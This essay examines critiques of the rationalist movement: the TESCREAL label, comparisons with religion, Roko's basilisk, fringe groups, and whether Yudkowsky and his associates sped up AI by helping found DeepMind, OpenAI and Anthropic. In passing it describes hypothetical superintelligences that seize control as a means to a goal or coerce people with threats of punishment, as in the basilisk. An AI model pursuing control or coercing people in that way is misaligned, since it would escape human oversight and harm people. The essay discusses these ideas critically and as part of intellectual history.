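The hardest case for the critique is that of Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres place in the same bundle. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to the development of more powerful AI because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, and believes that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. If one ideology explains both positions, it is hard to see which positions it rules out.

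Brennan, who uses the pair as an example, grants that both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies shaping it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers. "Liberal democracy" is a helpful name for what the two parties share, and TESCREAL could be helpful in the same way, but nobody could use "liberal democracy" to predict how an American will vote.

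Torres replies that the two camps want the same future but disagree about how to reach it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres describing the visions of the future held by effective accelerationists and effective altruists as "more or less identical". Truthdig likewise says that AI's boosters and its doomers have "common origins".

Common origins can explain why both men care so much about AI, but not why one wants to build it and the other wants to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 people who hold the shared assumptions, 50 want to race ahead with AI and 50 want to halt it. Of 100 people who do not hold them, 5 want to race, 5 want to halt and 90 rarely think about it. Everyone who holds the assumptions then has a strong view, compared with 10 per cent of those who do not. But strong views are evenly split in both groups, so knowing that someone holds the assumptions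 does not help predict which side she takes. Gebru and Torres claim that the ideology drives people to build AGI, but in this example it would drive just as many to oppose it.

More believers may have gone into building AI than into opposing it, but the real proportions are unknown. A majority in building would help Gebru and Torres's case, but they would have to show it by counting what people did, rather than by pointing to agreement about what might happen in a million years.

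Torres is also closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on policy. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, yet criticises Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, including nuclear-armed ones. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force. Torres could reply that some risks are worse than an imperfect ban. If a shared view of the distant future is enough to group Yudkowsky with Andreessen, agreement on what governments should do now should be enough to group him with Torres.

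The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman offers a better defence of the label in a Prospect article that DAIR recommends. He argues that the dispute between doomers and accelerationists crowds out more important questions, such as whom AI systems include and exclude. A debate between Yudkowsky and Andreessen would indeed leave out anyone who thinks that AI is an ordinary technology that harms people in ordinary ways. That is a reason to include other views, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Andreessen want the same thing.

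Brennan then criticises Torres's own ideal, pointing out that Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation and an end to economic growth. For most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, and 96 per cent do now. Brennan concludes that the two sides differ only over what utopia should look like. The survival figures are a strong argument against ending growth, but they are irrelevant to whether transhumanism descends from eugenics or whether longtermists undervalue the living.

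Andreessen, like Yudkowsky, does not appear to value AI for its own sake. His stated argument is that it would help sick children and hungry people, so a cheaper cure or a better harvest achieved without AI should satisfy him just as well. He might still want AI without those benefits, but a critic would have to show that from his actions.

### What later critics add

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the promised future is mostly impossible because settlements on Mars, uploaded minds and endless exponential growth run into physical and biological limits. He thinks billionaires like these ideas because they turn every problem into a technical one and promise an escape from death. If Becker is right, some people are devoting themselves to a means whose end they can never reach, which is a sad mistake but a different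 one from worshipping the means. His argument also does little to answer Yudkowsky's fear, because a machine would not need space travel to kill everyone on Earth.

Grba improves on the TESCREAL acronym by replacing it with three doctrines, transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which he calls the "techno-utopian complex". His list leaves out rationalism itself. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, wherever and whenever it occurs. It is much easier to check whether someone holds each of these doctrines than whether they belong to a scene. Yudkowsky holds some form of transhumanism, but his 2004 proposal would have had a superintelligence do what people would want, which is different from maximising well-being.

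Grba also makes good points about the weakness of expected-value reasoning when nobody knows the probabilities, and about the narrow background of the scholars who use it, most of them white men at rich Western institutions. To show where such reasoning can lead, he cites Bostrom's 2019 paper on dangerous technologies. One option Bostrom considers is making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can intervene before anyone uses such a technology. Grba worries that authoritarian governments will adopt the idea and ignore the reasons for it.

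Grba's case against the danger itself is weaker. He says there is no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would define domination for itself and make that its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would seek control only as a means of making paperclips, so his argument doesn't depend on software doing this. Grba's objection would work against the claim that all intelligent beings love power for its own sake.

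James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in who gains from such predictions. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), he argues that technology's "prophets" present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. He thinks the important question is who decides what kinds of intelligence we build, and that the public should. On this account, people can gain money and influence just by predicting superintelligence, even if it is nobody's final end or never exists.

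O'Sullivan's description fits the heads of AI companies. It also fit Yudkowsky in 2004, when he wanted to build a friendly superintelligence and did not propose to ask the public first, but it no longer fits him well. He now denies that superintelligence is inevitable, says that no one, himself included, knows how to make it safe, and wants governments to forbid it. O'Sullivan could still object that Yudkowsky's warnings help make everything else seem to depend on superintelligence.

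## AI as the movement's organising purpose, and the comparison with religion

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly because he could not persuade enough people to work on AI. In a 2011 interview he said that after trying for several years, he had started teaching the basic ideas people needed to follow his argument. He thought someone who has never noticed how badly intuition handles large numbers will donate to sick kittens before AI research that might save the world. He added that his institute had grown faster since he started teaching.

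A critic could cite LessWrong's *Rationality* as some evidence that rationality was only ever a recruiting tool, since it presents the 2015 e-book of 333 of the posts as an introduction to the ideas behind MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), as well as LessWrong itself. But when LessWrong opened in 2009, Yudkowsky asked its users not to discuss AI or the Singularity for the first couple of months, so that these subjects would not take over the site. In the interview he also called self-improving AI the best means to a further goal, that intelligent life originating with humans should survive, thrive and keep its values.

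In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people learn to reason well only when they have something to protect that matters more to them than being rational. One reader replied that they had nothing so important and asked whether they were doomed. Years later, one user advised that reader to meet people and read books until something inspired them, while another suggested a particular cause, asking whether reducing existential risk wasn't important enough.

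### Teaching people to think, for the sake of AI safety

Until December 2016, CFAR taught people to reason better whatever they wanted to do with the skill. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, then announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) that it would concentrate on people who might reduce existential risk, such as AI researchers and students choosing careers through effective altruism. She asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who reasoned badly. She also argued that CFAR should spread thinking skills instead of its own views about AI, because making AI safe is an unsolved research problem and nobody yet has opinions worth copying.

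She called this approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts. For a single forecast, the score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 50 per cent scores 0.25. A commenter pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting people's Brier scores would make them worse forecasters.

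A donor who planned to stop giving had a more serious objection. If CFAR officially holds that AI is the most important cause, and its staff work and socialise mainly with people who agree, they will be tempted to teach only the methods of reasoning that lead to that view, and they might not notice they are doing it. If nine in ten people admitted to a workshop already think AI is the greatest danger, nine in ten graduates will think so even if they learned nothing, and the staff may take this as a sign that the workshop works.

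Salamon apparently felt the difficulty. When Zolayvar (2016) opened a discussion of whether CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety, Salamon answered that it should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she hadn't found a clear way to say this. Pursuing something for its own sake can also serve a further goal, though the phrase sounds contradictory. A medical researcher may do most for patients by being curious about the disease, because someone who cares only about the cure may stop at the first result that seems to offer one. Likewise, people may work out how to make AI safe only if they are willing to follow an argument anywhere, including to the conclusion that AI is not the main danger. An organisation that has announced AI safety as its mission would find that conclusion hard to accept.

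From then on CFAR treated rationality largely as a means to AI safety, though it kept its general workshops, partly because it needed the income. AI safety was in turn a means to what Salamon called an "existential win", a stable and good future for humanity. Such an organisation can be built around AI without valuing AI, just as a malaria charity is built around malaria without valuing malaria. The analogy fits rationalists who want nobody to build a superintelligence better than it fits those who hope for a friendly one.

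### What the surveys can count

LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves since 2009, though not every year, and the site's *Surveys* lists the results. The number of respondents varies widely, with 3,083 in the survey behind the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* and 61 in the 2020 survey.

In 2013, a few years after the Sequences, 1,636 people took part in a survey on Yudkowsky's own site. When asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, roughly one respondent in seven chose AI, while engineered pandemics came first. That was almost a decade before ChatGPT, and the proportion choosing AI has very probably risen since.

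The 2023 survey had 558 respondents and shows what they do as well as what they believe:

| Answer in 2023 | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Work or study in AI | 15.6% |
| Work or study in practical computing | 34.8% |
| Have read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 38.2% |
| Have never attended a LessWrong meetup | 60.1% |
| Have attended a Secular Solstice, the movement's winter ceremony | 17.8% |
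| Have never visited the community in California | 82.5% |
| Are atheist and not spiritual | 67.1% |

The first figure includes both people who build AI and people who try to make it safe, but more than four-fifths of respondents still worked or studied in other fields. Respondents gave an average answer of 6.7 out of 10 when asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had filled up with posts on AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend. AI content came up often among both the best and the worst things respondents named about the site.

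The respondents chose to answer, and three-quarters of them found the survey on LessWrong itself. If people in AI were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share of people in AI would be about 6 per cent. If they were a third as likely, perhaps because they were busy, it would be about 36 per cent. The result also depends on who counts as a rationalist. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses from readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog. That is more than ten times as many as LessWrong's survey drew in 2023, and many of these readers may never visit LessWrong.

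People who work full-time for a cause may also differ from those who read about it. A comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that AI risk and biosecurity were the highest priorities both for effective altruists who worked for one of the movement's organisations (more than 500 people) and for those who did direct work on its causes (more than 800). The result applies to rationalists only as far as the two movements overlap, but it suggests how AI could be the purpose of most rationalist organisations even if most rationalists don't share that purpose.

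### A temple in Berkeley

*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), by Cade Metz of The New York Times, describes Lighthaven as a temple. Lighthaven is a gated complex of five buildings in Berkeley where rationalists meet. People gather there every Tuesday evening to read and discuss the Sequences. Each December, hundreds of people in the area celebrate the winter solstice with songs and stories. At one recent celebration, the master of ceremonies, Ozy Brennan, warned that everyone would die if people failed to deal with threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and professor of theology, told Metz that religion is "text and story and ritual", and that all of this applies to the rationalists.

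The movement's beliefs resemble those of a religion, as do its buildings and songs. Rationalists predict the arrival of a mind far greater than ours, which will either save people from disease and death or destroy them. In their account, a small group understood this before everyone else, and its writings explain it. Anyone who accepts the message has reason to change careers and give money. Critics infer that the movement is a religion in which AI has taken the place of God. Believers do not usually think of God as a tool, so if the critics are right, AI would look much more like an end in itself.

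Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, made an early version of this argument on his blog in *A Superlative Schema* (Carrico, 2007). He matched three traditional attributes of God with three hopes of technological futurists. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became greatly extended powers and lifespans, and perfect goodness became "superabundance". He argued that each hope gets its emotional force from theology, and that whatever sense it makes comes from something ordinary. He thought superintelligence, for example, had no content apart from the knowledge that people build up by checking one another's work. He also thought a fear of finitude lay behind all three hopes, and recommended democratic politics instead of joining a "Robot Cult".

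Carrico may be right about why superintelligence excites people, but a superintelligence in the movement's sense could still be ignorant of a great deal. Carrico's comparison with God is weakest on goodness. The young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be ethical as well as brilliant, but he had abandoned that view by 2007. Believers in the orthogonality thesis still attribute great knowledge and power to a superintelligence, but they don't think these guarantee goodness. A reader also objected that "Robot Cultist" should not cover everyone who thinks that powerful AI is possible, likely this century and very important.

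In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci found a similar inheritance. He focused mainly on the popular books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, which he compared with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is badly flawed, a new one is coming soon, and people will enter it in perfected bodies. For Moravec, that meant copying minds into machines. Geraci's pattern fits these optimists and Yudkowsky in 2000, when he hoped for a future without death. It fits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* less well, because that book promises no new world after the catastrophe.

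In the New Statesman, Watkins gives a more personal explanation. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004 at the age of nineteen, and Yudkowsky gave $1,800 to his own institute in his memory. Watkins thinks that Yudkowsky has been writing against death ever since, whatever his subject seemed to be. Watkins also borrows the critic Frank Kermode's idea that people always live in the middle of history and invent apocalypses to give it a shape. This might explain the appeal of both the hope and the fear, but it gives no reason to think either is mistaken, since a grieving man can be right about a danger. If Yudkowsky's real subject is death, he saw AI as a means of defeating it.

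A person can also organise their life around a being without worshipping it, as someone who lives in terror of the devil does. So even if the religious comparison holds in every other respect, it doesn't follow that Yudkowsky values AI as an end.

### Two definitions of religion

One common definition of religion requires belief in something supernatural, which few rationalists hold. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 0.5 per cent chance that anything supernatural exists and a 1 per cent chance that God does. A superintelligence would be a machine, and as early as 2000 Yudkowsky required Singularitarians to treat its arrival as a natural event. The median respondent did give a 10 per cent chance that we live in a computer simulation. The simulation's builders would be fairly close to a creator, since they would have made our world and could presumably suspend its laws, but the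 idea is hardly a creed when half of respondents gave it a chance of 10 per cent or less.

Other scholars define religion by what it does for a group. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that a religion unites people into a moral community through shared beliefs and practices concerning things they hold sacred. By this standard, the people who live near Lighthaven, read the Sequences together and sing at the solstice might well have a religion. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer there, told The New York Times that it all felt "mythic", and compared its appeal to the Manhattan Project's. The definition fits the wider movement badly, since most survey respondents in 2023 had never been to a meetup.

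Defining religion by what it does for its members also covers much that people normally call politics. The German Social Democrats before the First World War expected history to end capitalism and bring in a just society. They read Marx, celebrated May Day, and had party choirs and cycling clubs. Members paid dues and sometimes went to prison for the cause. If rationalism is a religion by this definition, so was German socialism, and one could say the same of many nationalist and environmental movements. Alexander made this reply in a 2015 essay, complaining that people can make nearly any group with shared beliefs look like a religion. The label may be accurate, but nobody can infer from it whether the group's predictions are true or whether the group treats its cause as an end.

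Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has written about technology as a religion, told Metz that the movement is close to being a cult because billions of dollars are at stake and its vision is changing lives around the world. But these are signs of influence, which most cults lack. His stronger point is that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of a fantastical future. An outsider can reasonably ask whether rationalists do this. The answer depends on where they put their money and whether the future they fear is really fantastical, and calling the movement a cult doesn't help establish either.

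The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who has studied how rationalism and effective altruism grew, focuses more on institutions. She told Metz that the two movements had built a well-funded ecosystem to "spread, amplify and validate their ideology". If the same donors pay for the research, the conferences and the training of new researchers, agreement among these people does less to validate their ideas than it seems to. The donor who objected to CFAR's new mission had a similar worry, which would apply equally to a network of free-market think tanks.

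Some rationalists have acknowledged the resemblance. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that every cause tends to become a cult unless its members work to prevent it. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for AI researchers, keeps a page of criticisms that includes the accusation of being a cult. LessWrong members have sometimes written "phyg" for "cult", moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that search engines would not link the word "cult" to the site. The solstice organisers deliberately borrowed from religious services because they thought people without a religion would miss the singing and the company.

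An exchange under Salamon's 2016 announcement shows both the appeal of a single leader and the resistance to one. A commenter called James Miller wrote that "To coordinate we need a leader that many of us would sacrifice for", and nominated Yudkowsky, Alexander and Peter Thiel. Other users gave far more votes to a reply saying that a single leader would make the leader's mistakes more damaging, and that people already accused LessWrong of being a personality cult. Miller accepted that the votes counted against him. Another commenter advised anyone who felt a need to sacrifice themselves for a leader to fix that in themselves first.

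### Roko's basilisk

The comparison with religion is hardest to dismiss for an argument that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. Roko imagined a superintelligence that wants to help humanity. Because people die every day until it exists, it would prefer to have been built sooner, and it could have been if those who knew of the need had given more money to the project. Those people can try to predict what it will do, and if they expect it to punish everyone who knew and held back, some of them will give more. Roko suggested that it might therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so reading the argument would put the reader in danger. Others later named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look.

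Roko relied on a kind of decision theory, which Yudkowsky had helped to develop, in which an agent takes account of how others predict it will behave. Suppose a driver finds a man stranded in the desert, and will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying. But a man who would not pay gets left in the desert, so it is better to be the sort of man who pays. Roko argued that the machine could similarly have reason to punish people, even though this would not change what they had already done, because the threat of punishment could influence them before the machine existed.

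The argument fails even on these terms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the machine counts carrying out the punishments as equivalent to losing 10 lives, and would save 1,000 lives by arriving earlier if everyone it threatened gave in. If 5 per cent give in, the threat produces a net gain of 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 lives. If nobody does, it produces a net loss of 10. The machine therefore has no reason to threaten people who refuse on principle. The driver can also look the stranded man in the face, whereas nobody in 2010 could inspect a superintelligence that did not exist. For all anyone knew, a different machine would punish the people who had helped the first one.

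Yudkowsky rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. He later said that he had not believed the argument, but was appalled that anyone who thought an idea could harm its readers would publish it. The ban made the basilisk famous, and it looked like a priesthood keeping a dangerous text from the laity. One user complained at the time that the censorship was doing more damage than the idea, and noted that the ban's supporters were mostly closer to Yudkowsky's institute than its opponents were.

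As far as anyone knows, very few people believed the argument. Reports from 2010 mention one or two people who had nightmares about it. According to the Alignment Forum, it could trouble only people with assumptions found almost exclusively on LessWrong, and most of those people rejected it anyway. One respondent quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called it "silly and mildly off-putting", a "Rational Devil" to go with the superintelligent "Rational Messiah". It was closer to an embarrassment than to the doctrine Metz suggests by calling it "a Rationalist belief". A CFAR student wrote in 2016 that the reaction they most dreaded on mentioning rationalists was "oh, the basilisk people?"

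Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, in which people who consider themselves secular think in religious patterns. She compares it with Pascal's wager. The two arguments are clearly similar, and both raise the problem of choosing among rival gods. The episode shows that rationalist premises can lead to an idea of hell and a demand that people give everything they have. But someone who gave money because of the basilisk would be trying to avoid punishment, not valuing AI for its own sake.

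### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Critics also point to groups on the movement's edge that did serious harm. Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, tried to improve the world by developing new theories of psychology. Many of its staff lived together, and its group house in Oakland hosted the first international effective altruism summit in 2013, according to The New York Times. In 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of her time there. She described long sessions in which colleagues examined one another's minds, and a growing fear of harmful mental "objects" that could pass from person to person. Members thought they might be among the few people able to save the world, which she said made leaving frightening.

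AI played a minor part in this story. Leverage's people worried about the fate of civilisation and knew the arguments about superintelligence, but their main project was psychology. According to Curzi, the damage came from beliefs about the mind and the group's importance. AI was more central to the account that a former MIRI researcher published soon afterwards. She linked her psychotic episode in 2017 partly to the institute's secrecy and to colleagues' belief that the world might end within years. Others who had been there disputed her explanation and blamed a different circle of friends.

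The Zizians were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. She had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe, and had attended CFAR's training. Ziz and others later turned against CFAR and MIRI, and police arrested four of them in 2019 at a protest outside a CFAR reunion. Journalists have connected six deaths between 2022 and 2025 to people in or around the group. The dead include a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged several people.

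Ziz took AI and the basilisk's style of reasoning seriously, and wrote of having feared that hostile AIs would torture people who tried to save the world. The group also held that eating animals is a monstrous crime, that the two halves of a brain can be different people, and that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. The last idea clearly comes from rationalist decision theory, and is dangerous in a dispute with a landlord or the police. Expecting an AI catastrophe probably made ordinary rules seem trivial by comparison. But nobody has shown that any of the killings was meant to hasten or prevent superintelligence.

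Like medical case reports, these accounts can show that something is possible and suggest how it happened, but they can't show how often it happens. People heard about these groups because they went wrong, and nobody writes an exposé of a shared house where nothing serious happened. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many people were exposed to the ideas. Ten violent people would be one in 308 of those who answered the 2016 survey, but one in 5,000 if the movement has 50,000 followers. Even an accurate rate would mean little unless we knew how often similar people, many of them young, isolated and far from home, end up in serious trouble in other intense groups or on their own.

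The comparison would have to include people the movement helped. Joseph, who found the movement at fourteen through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story, told Metz that a gay teenager in Kansas with no support from religion might find real acceptance there. Nobody has counted how many such teenagers the movement has helped, either.

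## Whether the movement sped up the AI it warned about

A critic of the rationalists can set their motives aside and look only at effects, because people can help build AI whether they love it, fear it or just hope to get rich. On this version of the charge, rationalists made superintelligence seem near and more important than anything else. Their arguments drew talented people and rich backers into a field that most investors ignored, and those people founded companies that would otherwise have come later or not at all. If so, Yudkowsky helped create the industry he now wants governments to close.

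Although reporters and biographers can document who met whom and who paid, nobody can document what would have happened without those meetings and payments. Several of the people who have offered opinions about this run AI companies or own shares in them.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky's institute used to run a conference called the Singularity Summit. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist from London, spoke there about building artificial general intelligence, as JPT's *DeepMind and Google* recounts. He was starting a company, DeepMind, and wanted to meet Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

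Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, tells much the same story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Thiel got half the company for what Mallaby thinks was an absurdly low price, but there was "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. Hassabis knew what other investors were like from the 1990s, when he was raising money for a computer games company and a London venture capitalist gave him lunch and far too much to drink, then offered him a job as a currency trader. Hassabis may have had no plan B in 2010, but two years later advances in machine learning would have made his pitch much easier.

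Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and has funded much of the movement's work, sometimes appears with Thiel in lists of DeepMind's original backers. He has corrected this, saying that his fund joined only the second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Yudkowsky's influence on the founders' beliefs is harder to establish than his help with funding. All three had some connection with him, according to Metz and colleagues, but one of them, Shane Legg, found his purpose in a book by Ray Kurzweil. Legg told TIME that he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer and concluded there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He took this seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate in AI. LessWrong published his forecast in a 2011 interview, years after he had made it.

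The rationalist writer Zack Davis nevertheless thinks that Yudkowsky could persuade engineers in a way Kurzweil could not. Davis was writing to Cade Metz, who was working on a book about the movement's hidden influence on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that promises of immortality sound like religion to most educated people, while the rationalists' way of reasoning about probability seemed credible to engineers who already spoke the language of science. He also observes that nobody has heard of the Summit since Kurzweil's Singularity University bought its name in 2012. Davis's argument may well explain why Yudkowsky gathered a community and Kurzweil did not. But it took only one convinced reader, Legg, to help found DeepMind, and Kurzweil had convinced him.

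### Musk, Google and OpenAI

About two years after meeting Thiel, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow him there. Musk was silent for a while, then said, according to Mallaby, that he thought he wanted to do AI too. He soon invested in DeepMind.

Warning someone that a technology could destroy the world also tells him how powerful it is. Musk is the clearest example of someone who started building AI because of such a warning. But he heard it from Hassabis, and neither account of the lunch traces it to Yudkowsky.

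Musk later tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, meaning Larry Page, according to Fortune (2023), which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Google bought it anyway in 2014. After the quarrel in which Page called him a "specieist", Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI before the end of 2015. Fortune (2023), reporting on Altman's brief removal from OpenAI, says the founders made it a non-profit because they feared Google would gain a monopoly.

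Musk was motivated by competition as well as fear for humanity. He had tried to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis had turned him down partly because Musk did not own enough computers. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the "specieist" story again in April 2026, around the time of his court case against Altman, when it helped him to have founded OpenAI for noble reasons. Musk might have started an AI company for either motive, so nobody can say with confidence that OpenAI would not exist without the fear.

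### Altman's remark

The most quoted evidence against Yudkowsky is a post by Altman of 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

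The reporting on Thiel supports the point about DeepMind. Altman is a reasonable witness about the people Yudkowsky got interested in AGI, at least if he was one of them. His claim about OpenAI is more surprising. He was there when the founders decided to start it, but the published accounts attribute the decision to Musk's quarrel with Page and Google's purchase of DeepMind, without giving Yudkowsky a direct role. Altman did not explain the claim, but he may have meant that Yudkowsky's arguments had taught the founders what to fear from Google.

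He also had reasons to exaggerate. Yudkowsky had recently been blaming people like him for the coming end of humanity, and it suits the head of an AI company to share the responsibility with a critic. He then suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his contribution, but he was almost certainly teasing.

Yudkowsky can't treat the remark as unimportant, however, because he thinks starting OpenAI was a disaster. He has written that the launch ruined humanity's chances of survival, and that everything else its founders ever did is negligible by comparison. If Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision, Yudkowsky shares some of the blame.

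### Anthropic and its backers

Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He was unhappy when OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft because he thought the company was becoming too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others unsuccessfully asked the board to remove Altman, then left. In 2021 about fifteen of them founded Anthropic to build AI under tighter controls. By 2023 Anthropic had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

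Anthropic's first investors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both fund work on AI safety. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He discussed the Anthropic investment with Soares and Yudkowsky at about the time he made it, and he accepts that people may fairly ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it. He argues that well-known AI researchers raise money easily, so Anthropic would have started just as easily with ordinary venture capital. He is less sure that the investment made no difference to recruitment, since backers known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic hire people who cared about it too.

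Another rationalist, Wei Dai, had the chance to invest in Anthropic but declined because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or give himself a reason to think well of them. His refusal presumably did not delay the company. But a problem with Tallinn's argument is that every investor can say somebody else would have paid, which would leave nobody responsible for a company they all funded.

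Talented people have followed the money to AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who called for more decency towards machines in his essays on the fear of AI, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. One person's career doesn't establish a trend, but his shows how easily someone can now go from worrying about AI to helping a company make it.

| Link in the argument | How well supported |
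|---|---|
| Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor | Documented |
| DeepMind had no other possible backer in 2010 | Hassabis's biographer's judgement |
| Fear of Google's control of AI helped to bring about OpenAI | Documented, but Musk also had competitive motives |
| Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI | Claimed by Altman, an interested party |
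| Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic at the start | Documented, by Tallinn's own account among others |
| Anthropic would have raised the money without them | Claimed by Tallinn, an interested party |
| Powerful AI would have come years later without these companies | Inferred |

### How much sooner?

The last row matters most, but deep learning had causes other than the movement. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students trained a neural network to recognise flowers, dogs and cars with an accuracy that startled their colleagues. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million. Hinton then held an auction, and Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid to hire the three of them. DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work for Google. None of this depended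 on Yudkowsky, and Page had his own reason to be interested in AI, since his father had worked on it as an academic.

After 2012, then, somebody was going to spend heavily on AI. The companies with rationalist connections may still have made it come sooner, because large firms don't always build what they can. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its executives reportedly declined to spend heavily on such models even after OpenAI had published GPT-3. They changed their minds when ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind hadn't been very worried about OpenAI until then either, but soon afterwards Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war".

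The effect of Yudkowsky's introduction depends heavily on how long Google would have hesitated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an even chance that DeepMind would have failed without Thiel, and a 60 per cent chance that nobody would have started anything like OpenAI without DeepMind. If ChatGPT or its equivalent would then have come four years later, the introduction brought it forward by an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 years. If Google would have released an equivalent only a year later on its own, the average falls to 0.3 years, or less than four months. This calculation covers only one route and leaves out everyone who went into AI after reading LessWrong, whom nobody has counted.

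Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity has no idea how to make a superintelligence safe and needs all the time it can get, so by their standards losing a year, or even four months, would be serious. The same estimate would hardly trouble someone who thinks the danger is small, but that person has little reason to make the accusation.

Each attempt to put AI in safer hands added another competitor, and this pattern may be more damaging than any one introduction. DeepMind's founders believed they understood the risks and were therefore the right people to build AI. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with it, and Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI. Mallaby says every early laboratory began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

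The Singularity Institute had reasoned in the same way when it set out to build advanced AI before anyone careless did. Yudkowsky wanted a small project with a proof of safety, not a mass-market chatbot. But people who accepted his premise about the race and were more optimistic about safety had a strong reason to start a company. No source shows that the founders got this reasoning from him, and people worried about a rival could easily arrive at it on their own.

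### What the same people did for safety

People connected with the movement also helped create the field of AI safety, so the harm from speeding up AI has to be weighed against whatever that field has achieved. Legg has led a team at DeepMind working on how to keep very capable systems from developing harmful goals. In 2023 he gave researchers a 70 per cent chance of solving this problem by 2028, which most MIRI researchers would have thought wildly optimistic. But if Google had built AI without Legg, it might have had no such team for years.

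Work on making AI safe is hard to separate from work on making it more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They wanted to give machines goals that are difficult to write down. The method also turned language models, which had only continued the text they were given, into assistants that follow instructions, and this made them far easier to sell. Christiano might reply that someone else would have found the method soon, and that chatbots without it would have been more dangerous. Both may be true, but a safety technique that makes a product usable still speeds up the development of the next one.

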